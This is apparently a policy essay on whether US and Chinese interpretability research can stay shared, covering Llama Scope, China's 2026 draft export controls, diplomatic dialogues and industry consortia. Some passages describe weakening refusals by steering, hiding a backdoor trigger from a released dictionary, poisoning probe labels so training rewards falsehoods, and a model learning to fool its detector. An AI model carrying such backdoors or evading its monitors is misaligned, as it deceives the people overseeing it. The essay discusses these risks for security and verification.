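Chinese researchers have nevertheless published some of the field's most useful tools. In October 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers. For each layer the team trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder, which copy activations at different points, and one transcoder. It made each of these in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features:

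$$32 \times 4 \times 2 = 256$$

Two months later the American start-up Goodfire launched Ember, which sold access to a dictionary for one layer of the chat version of the same model. Fudan, a Chinese university, had already released much of what Ember offered for free. Its dictionaries covered every layer, although the team had trained them on the base version, which is not trained for conversation. They were also less convenient than Ember because users had to run the model and write the steering code themselves.

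American researchers depend on Chinese releases too. Goodfire demonstrated its engineering for very large models on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and it tested its claims about neurons on a Qwen model. Alibaba based its Qwen dictionaries on the approach of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. This exchange exists because companies in both countries published weights and methods without negotiating any agreement, and it could shrink quickly if they stopped.

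### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could limit such exchanges. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Twenty-three of them concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

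Neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation of it mentions interpretability. According to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry would, for example, ban the export of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

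An interpretability result could fall indirectly under the last of these headings. If a ministry trained a model on classified records and then had a dictionary of its features made, those features could hint at what the records covered. Officials could then reasonably treat the dictionary as part of the model's core technology. A dictionary for an ordinary Qwen model is much harder to fit under any of the published examples, although borderline cases would depend on the detailed technical definitions.

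The ministry exempts technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, so the controls do not cover the steering equation or Llama Scope. The rules for listed technology that is not yet public depend on how it would leave the country. The table applies the ministry's explanation to actions a Chinese interpretability team might want to take.

| Action | Treatment under the draft |
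|---|---|
| Discuss a method already in a published paper | Outside the controls |
| Release a restricted technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Use a restricted technology in joint research that draws on overseas resources | Automatic licence |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
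| Sell a restricted private technique to a foreign company | Licence needed |
| Export a technology on the banned list | Not allowed |

The ministry's spokesperson said that exporters would receive an automatic licence almost as soon as they filed for it, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The joint research provision matters most for interpretability because it would let Chinese researchers contribute unpublished work to a project abroad by filing little more than a form.

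The rule on programming interfaces could also help foreign inspectors. If a Chinese developer let them send text to a restricted model and returned only a probe's reading, this would look like ordinary remote access, which needs no licence. Returning the full activations would reveal far more about the model, and the ministry's explanation doesn't cover that case.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. They must report the recipient, destination, purpose and price. Registration also applies when a foreign party takes control of a company that owns listed technology. If OpenAI tried to buy a Chinese counterpart of Goodfire that owned a listed technique, the purchase would have to be registered.

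The first signs were fairly permissive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing. Both are leading companies, and state media were following their paperwork, so they may have had an easier time than a small laboratory would. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics emphasised that export control usually doesn't mean a ban, but he expected a full assessment of the rules to take time.

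The motives for the revision are also in dispute, though the two accounts could both be true. The ministry's spokesperson described it as routine and aimed at no particular country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) calls it Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to competition with Washington.

American export rules also generally exempt published technology, with exceptions such as some encryption software. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models while exempting open-weight ones. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply.

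In both countries, publishing a technique usually exempts it from export controls, but if a company keeps the technique secret for commercial reasons, its government can still control it later. Commercial secrecy could therefore make a future security restriction more effective, even if no official asked for the secrecy.

### Researchers writing papers together

Official rules matter less if researchers already collaborate across borders, and many do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and still held that position when the data ended, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

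These figures are a weak guide to interpretability today. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the counts were incomplete, so the series ends before most of the work on sparse autoencoders and before investors took an interest. It also covers all of AI safety, not only interpretability. A paper by American, Chinese and British authors is counted twice, once for China and once for Britain. Authors are classified by the location of their organisation, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts as American, and the figures may therefore understate personal connections between American and Chinese researchers.

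Collaboration within companies has mattered at least as much. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there, led by Kaiming He, introduced deep residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. This makes very deep networks much easier to train. Language models use the same design, and many of the dictionaries that interpretability researchers train today take apart that running total.

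A government official could see the publication of residual networks as a warning, because it gave rivals the same benefits as everyone else. Bucknall and colleagues cite residual networks as work that greatly advanced the frontier, and they describe how American joint ventures helped China build its technology industry.

Academics who want to collaborate now face more checks. Universities and governments typically ask them to look up partners on sanctions lists, consider possible military links and check whether the subject falls under export controls. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these procedures involve assessing the particular technology. An academic might confirm that a co-author's university has no military ties without anyone asking whether the joint paper describes a steering equation or a method that makes training cheaper.

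### The record of talks

Interpretability gets much less attention in diplomacy than in journals. The longest-running unofficial dialogue covered here is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of meetings up to early 2024. They dealt with military AI: human control over nuclear weapons, the law of war, and a glossary of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems". For the official talks that were about to begin, Brookings suggested discussing military uses, attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and faked videos, but not interpretability.

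The US and Chinese governments held their first dedicated AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. No comparable official dialogue followed until Presidents Trump and Xi announced a new one on AI safety in May 2026. After Xi visited the United States that autumn, the governments agreed to start discussions on AI, according to China Money Network.

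Shortly before the visit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for such talks from 1 to 5 on how feasible and how valuable progress would be. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

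Across both groups, the best combined ratings went to chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, threats from non-state groups, and nuclear risk. Kimmel notes that the two governments' interests generally align on most of these threats. Interpretability is not among the topics he names. The sample was small, with thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts, and they were rating topics for talks between governments, where the bar is higher than at a scientific conference.

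Scientists have given interpretability more attention than governments have. Chinese researchers attended the two Singapore conferences, in April 2025 and May 2026, where participants discussed it as a priority for safety research. These conferences came closest to putting interpretability on a shared agenda, but the participants were recommending research to the whole world, and the American and Chinese governments did not agree to do any of it together.

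Negotiators may have been silent on interpretability partly because they have little to arrange. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for rivals to cooperate on technology, including risks neither can manage alone, the need to prevent accidental escalation, and projects too expensive for one country, such as the International Space Station. A dictionary suite is expensive for a university, but Google DeepMind paid for one by itself. Researchers in both countries can read the same papers without a treaty. Governments would have more to discuss if they wanted to use interpretability to check each other's models, because they would need to design a probe together and have trusted hardware.

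### Whether commercial secrecy has blocked cooperation

None of these accounts of US-China relations blames commercial secrecy for preventing a joint interpretability project, or any joint AI safety project. Kimmel attributes failed dialogues mostly to politics. China suspended several sets of talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022, and did not answer the American defence secretary's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident. He also describes governments that want the prestige of talks without conceding anything.

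Kimmel describes commercial secrets as property that each side fears the other will steal. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. The agreement was short-lived and, in his view, unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. American critics of cooperation now complain of "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

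Bucknall and colleagues come closest to naming commercial secrecy as a barrier. They suggest that states could share a safety technique if it lowered global risk and did not reveal "sensitive commercial or national security-relevant information". They are proposing a condition for future cooperation, not describing a project that fell through. The 2026 Singapore document similarly excluded sensitive intellectual property from its general argument for sharing.

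The lack of documented harm from commercial secrecy is fairly weak evidence that it does none. Governments have not tried to run a joint interpretability programme, so no company has had to refuse to take part. A company that never offers its results also leaves no trace in the diplomatic record. A reporter found out when OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their plan to test each other's models, but both companies are American and under intense scrutiny. A similar decision between a laboratory in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou might never become public.

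### Three results a state might share

The effect of commercial secrecy is clearer when we consider what a state could safely hand over. The table rates three results on the four risks from Bucknall and colleagues. The ratings extend their method to interpretability and involve some judgement.

| Risk | Published steering method | Dictionary for an open-weight model | Client's private training pipeline |
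|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the frontier | No additional effect | Unlikely | Real if the technique works on large models |
| Advances a rival | No additional effect | Small, mostly saved time and computing | Potentially large |
| Exposes sensitive information | None | Little | The client's data, model and methods |
| Opening for harm | Nothing that publication hasn't already given | Missing or misleading features | Tampering with code, labels or weights |

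#### A published steering method

Anyone who has read the equation for feature steering can add a feature's direction to a model's activation. Some uses are harmful, since a user of an open-weight model can weaken its refusals. But the risk of sharing the method with a rival is what it adds to the rival's abilities, and an American who explains the equation at a conference adds close to nothing to what a Chinese laboratory could already do.

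An experienced engineer who spends a month in a rival's laboratory passes on practical know-how that published equations don't contain. A state worried about its lead might therefore allow lectures but object to such visits. Even a visit to share steering methods would probably do little to help a rival build better models, because prompting worked better than steering in the tests on Gemma.

#### A dictionary for an open-weight model

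Llama Scope is a good example because it is already public. It describes a model that anyone could download, so it reveals no secret about Meta's technology. Its dictionaries save other laboratories the work of training 256 networks, which is a small gain for a country that can train its own. They don't make the model more capable.

The less obvious risk runs from the giver to the receiver. Suppose a state released an open-weight model with a hidden trigger phrase, together with a dictionary that left out the direction the trigger uses. The phrase occurs once in a million tokens. On ordinary tokens the dictionary fails to reproduce 10 per cent of the activation, and on the trigger it fails to reproduce 60 per cent. The average over a million tokens is then

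$$\frac{999{,}999 \times 10 + 60}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10.00005\ \text{per cent}$$

No inspector would notice if the dictionary's training text left out a phrase that triggers harmful behavior. Training a second dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because the inspector's own text might never contain the phrase. The recipient can safely use the dictionary for research but shouldn't accept it as proof that the model is harmless. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, as a partial remedy for the similar problem of hidden backdoors. Publishing the training text and code along with the dictionary would let outsiders look for omissions too.

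Researchers can still share a dictionary for an open-weight model, and publishing it makes it safer to use as well as easier to get. The Chinese draft would not stop them from exchanging one that is already public.

#### A client's private training pipeline

If an American developer hired an interpretability company to reduce its model's errors, the pipeline they built would include labelled examples, probes, the code that turns probe readings into rewards, and settings that took months of failed runs to find. If it worked as well on a frontier model as Goodfire's published hallucination system did on Gemma, a rival with its own models and chips could use it to improve those models. A leading state would want to avoid giving that kind of help.

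Besides the training method, the pipeline would reveal the width of the model's layers through the probes, and it might expose customers' conversations if the labelled examples came from them. If engineers from both countries worked on the live system, one of them could alter the labels so that the probe gave high scores to a certain kind of false statement, and reinforcement learning would then train the model to make such statements.

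The developer has reason to refuse even without these security arguments. It paid for the pipeline to make its product better than its competitors', and its contract with the supplier probably forbids disclosure. Commercial and national interests both favor secrecy here, so it is hard to tell from outside which one explains why a result stays private. A Chinese developer would be in much the same position, and would need permission to sell its pipeline abroad if the pipeline used a listed technology.

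Some of what the engineers learned from the project could still be shared, most importantly any failures. If training against a probe had taught the model to fool it, other developers would want to know, because they might be relying on similar detectors. Kimmel proposes that the two governments talk directly about incidents they have observed and what they learned about managing the risks. A warning like this would suit those talks, since it could describe what kind of detector failed, how long the training ran and how the engineers found out, without including the labels, the code or the model.

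## How other industries kept research shared after a market formed

A developer that has paid for a private training pipeline is unlikely to give it to a competitor, but the two may still gain by sharing other research. Chipmakers and drug companies have done this for decades while competing for the same customers. American chipmakers started the Sematech consortium in 1987. The SNP Consortium began mapping common differences in human DNA in 1999, and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) has worked out the shapes of human proteins since about 2003. The United States did something similar in the 1960s when it told the Soviet Union, its rival, how it locked its nuclear weapons.

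| Case | What the parties shared | What they kept private | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sematech | Equipment tests, standards, anonymous performance figures | Each member's own manufacturing research | Chipmakers; the US Defense Department until 1996 |
| SNP Consortium | A map of DNA differences | Drugs and therapies based on it | Drug and technology companies, the Wellcome Trust |
| SGC | Protein structures, laboratory compounds, antibodies | Members' own drug research | Drug companies, charities, public funders |
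| Weapon locks | The basic design | Weapon designs and more advanced locks | The US government |

### Sematech

Fourteen chipmakers had joined Sematech by 1988. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) gives its planned budget as $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Each member was to pay 1 per cent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 per cent of the industry's half. Even the largest member would therefore pay at most $15 million a year.

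Sematech's members first tried to develop manufacturing methods together, on two production lines for memory chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that this did not work well. Some companies expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. They also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Sematech's charter kept it out of its members' market by barring it from making chips for sale, so it could not easily run at that volume.

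Sematech then turned to the companies that made chipmaking machines. The US Congress's audit agency reported that the nine largest of these suppliers were American in 1979, but that Japanese firms held four of the top six places by 1989 (GAO 1990). Every member bought such machines, so better ones would help them all. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, Sematech agreed performance targets with suppliers and helped pay for their research. Members also compared about fifty measures of their performance anonymously, so that each company could recognise only its own figures. One company learned from the comparison that its electricity was the most expensive in the group, and it negotiated a cheaper rate.

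Most research stayed private. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), members spent far more on their own manufacturing processes than Sematech did, and would not commit their best engineers to the consortium. Moore and CSIS both say that companies sent good people. Moore may have been generous because he had helped create the consortium, but the newspaper article appeared before the change of direction had produced results.

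American chipmakers regained much of their market share in the 1990s, though Moore thought Sematech was only one of many causes. Three members left Sematech in 1992. The government stopped funding it in 1996, after spending about $850 million, and the remaining companies then paid more than they had before. Their willingness to pay more without a subsidy is the best evidence that they found the research useful.

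The economists Irwin and Klenow estimated that Sematech membership slightly reduced companies' own research spending, and concluded that the consortium mostly saved members from duplicating each other's work. Flamm and Wang argue that this conclusion does not follow from the estimate. They also describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Shares in companies that both made and used chips, such as IBM, gained strongly, while shares in companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little. One plausible explanation is that firms benefit most from shared research on things they use, because competition soon forces them to pass on to customers any savings on things they sell.

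Despite Sematech's success, essentially no other American companies joined after the founders, according to Moore, and foreign firms replaced those that left. Sematech had turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, but it began working with foreign chipmakers in 1995, once the American industry had recovered. It later became part of a research centre in Albany, New York. A writer on the trade site SemiWiki, in *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*, suggested that pooling research made sense when there were 50 to 100 chip companies but much less when three or four very large ones could each afford the work alone. Frontier AI already looks more like the later chip industry.

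### The SNP Consortium

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Drug companies wanted a map of SNPs because these differences might help explain who gets a disease or responds to a medicine. By 1997, owning such a map was already commercially valuable. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) reports that Abbott Laboratories planned to invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset to build private SNP databases and patent the most promising finds.

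Other drug companies could have bought their own access, as SmithKline Beecham had when it paid $125 million for exclusive access to one company's collection of an earlier kind of genetic data. Merck had instead paid university researchers to produce the same kind of data and publish it, starting with $10 million in 1994. The SNP Consortium followed Merck's example on a larger scale.

The consortium gave each company a SNP map for far less than it would have spent alone. Glaxo had estimated that a first map, with 150,000 SNPs, would cost it $250 million, and every other company would have needed its own, according to *New Paradigms in Industry* (Morgan, 2003). Morgan worked for the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity that founded the consortium with ten drug companies. The charity contributed $14 million of an estimated $45 million, according to *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* (Russo),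 which left about $3 million for each company, or about an eightieth of Glaxo's estimate. Cheaper sequencing probably accounts for part of that difference. The consortium found 1.8 million SNPs, six times its target, according to *How did the SGC get formed?* (Edwards, 2013).

Morgan says the companies published the map partly because competitors who kept it among themselves risked breaking American antitrust law. According to *Genomics in the public domain*, the companies also hoped that regulators would more readily approve drugs tied to genetic tests if any scientist could check the markers. The consortium released its data to members and the public at the same time, about every three months.

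Publication alone might not have stopped an outsider from patenting SNPs from the map and charging the companies that had paid to find them. A committee of lawyers from the companies and the charity therefore had the consortium file patent applications on bundles of SNPs, solely to establish the date of each discovery. If the consortium found a SNP in March and published it in June, another company that found it independently and applied for a patent in May would appear to have been first. A March filing by the consortium would mean that the company's claim was no longer new. The consortium charged no licence fees, and its members remained free to patent drugs they developed with the map.

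By 2005, according to Sturdy, even the most confident commercial rivals had decided to release their own SNPs, and private money had helped end the market for them. Sturdy doubts that public spirit had much to do with it. He argues that the large drug companies were protecting their position by denying small biotechnology firms control over something the drug companies all needed. Alan Williamson, who designed Merck's project, said that research tools were generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies, though those tools were the main product of the firms he was undercutting.

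Frontier developers worried about depending on Goodfire could do the same by funding good public tools that make Goodfire's less valuable. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases may already have a little of this effect, whether or not that was the intent.

### The Structural Genomics Consortium

The same drug companies and the Wellcome Trust then planned the SGC, a charity that would determine the three-dimensional structures of medically important proteins and publish them. A structure helps chemists design a molecule that fits the protein, but developing a drug takes much more work.

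The SGC keeps its research open through its *Open Science Policy*, last reviewed in June 2020, which bars its scientists from applying for patents on their research or letting a collaborator restrict how others use the results in research. While they hold an SGC post, the rule covers all their projects, even those unrelated to the SGC. A scientist who wants an exception must ask the board, and if the board refuses, must give up either the project or the post. The companies that fund the SGC face no such limit on work they do elsewhere, so they may privately develop a drug from a published structure and patent the drug.

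The companies still have to tell someone what they want studied, which could reveal their plans to competitors. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, found that the SGC, by acting as an intermediary, let firms disclose their research problems with little competitive harm. An interpretability body could do the same for AI developers. A developer might be embarrassed to announce that it can't tell when its model is being deceptive, but willing to tell a trusted laboratory that wanted to study the problem in an open model.

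The SGC attracted more money as it grew, and by 2014 nine of the twelve largest drug companies had invested nearly $100 million, according to Singer (2014), in *Uncovering the Mysteries of the Human Genome for the World to Use*. It kept its no-patent rule as it moved closer to the market, from describing proteins to making chemical probes, which are small molecules that block a particular protein so that researchers can see what the protein does. It gives the probes away too. It probably helped that turning a probe into a licensed medicine still takes years of expensive work, which each company can do in private.

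### Permissive action links

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, the locks that block unauthorised nuclear detonation, for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed them in a public speech at the University of Michigan, hoping the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. The American government had developed the locks and no company had a product to protect, so officials could share the idea without negotiating with an owner.

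In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has shared weapon lock technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. Soviet engineers needed only a general description of the simple early locks to build their own. Later locks were part of the weapon's electronics, and much of the skill needed to build them was not written down. Helping another country build one therefore took long contact between weapons scientists, which could reveal how the weapons worked. In the 1990s the United States declined to share lock technology with China.

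A detector built into a developer's training system is more like the later locks than the early ones. But interpretability may also make a model better, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Locks still had some military value, since a government can station weapons more widely if it trusts the controls. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar risk with AI, where safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment and so speed up its use.

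### Whether interpretability meets the same conditions

These consortia show what made it possible to keep sharing research after a market formed, but they aren't evidence of how often sharing survives, because they are well known partly for having lasted.

#### An input that the funders use but do not sell

Frontier developers sell access to models and use interpretability as a tool, much as drug companies sold drugs and used SNPs. They would therefore all benefit from a shared way to measure how good a dictionary is, which the field lacks. Such a test would resemble Sematech's work on equipment standards. It would need little secret information and would help developers judge what suppliers offered them.

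Anthropic fits this pattern less well because Dario Amodei has said it will try to win customers with interpretability. A company in that position would have reason to support shared tests but keep its best methods private. Sematech's members did much the same with their manufacturing research.

The savings are also smaller. Glaxo faced a cost of $250 million, but a company can collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for a few thousand dollars, which is too little to justify a consortium. Covering every layer of a large model, or having agents run experiments on millions of neurons, would cost enough to be worth splitting.

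#### A funder that wants openness

Funding from outside the industry helped bring companies into shared research. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the National Research Council's discussion of Sematech, thought the consortium was unlikely to have formed without the government. The Wellcome Trust could insist on open results because it existed to improve health and had no drugs to sell. Interpretability has some funding of this kind, including $9 million from the National Science Foundation for a shared research service. Goodfire has raised 23 times that amount from investors, who need the company to sell products.

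A public funder might do more by attaching conditions than by trying to match that sum. It could pay for dictionaries of open-weight models on the SGC's terms, with prompt publication and no patents, and leave companies free to use them in private. The terms would also have to cover secrecy, because a ban on patents would not stop an interpretability researcher from withholding a training method from competitors.

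#### A subject that nobody owns

The SNP Consortium could publish its map without exposing any company's property, because no company owned human DNA. An open-weight model is the nearest equivalent in AI. A closed model is more like the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad, an American company, held a monopoly on commercial testing of these genes in the United States, so it received almost all the samples and was uniquely placed to find new variants. According to *Sorry you asked?*, it stopped sharing most of its data with public databases in 2004. The developer of a closed model controls access more tightly than Myriad did, because patients could still give blood to a university laboratory, while outsiders have no similar way to get the model's activations.

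The comparison with DNA also fails because a map of an open model doesn't stay useful for as long. A SNP map made in 2001 still describes people today, whereas a dictionary for Llama 3.3 is of little use for studying the next model. A consortium would have to keep paying for new maps, and each might be out of date before most researchers had learned to use it. Methods and software last longer, so they are probably a better use of shared money.

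#### A long way from the shared result to the product

Drug companies could give away a protein structure because each still had years of private work in which to get ahead. If a shared probe can improve a competitor's model within a few hundred training steps, as Goodfire's probes improved Gemma, developers will be much less willing to share it. They could still agree to share earlier-stage work, such as tests, software and findings on open models, but somebody would have to decide what to include and revise that decision as the techniques improved. Sematech's members were able to change their whole programme within a few years because they ran it themselves.
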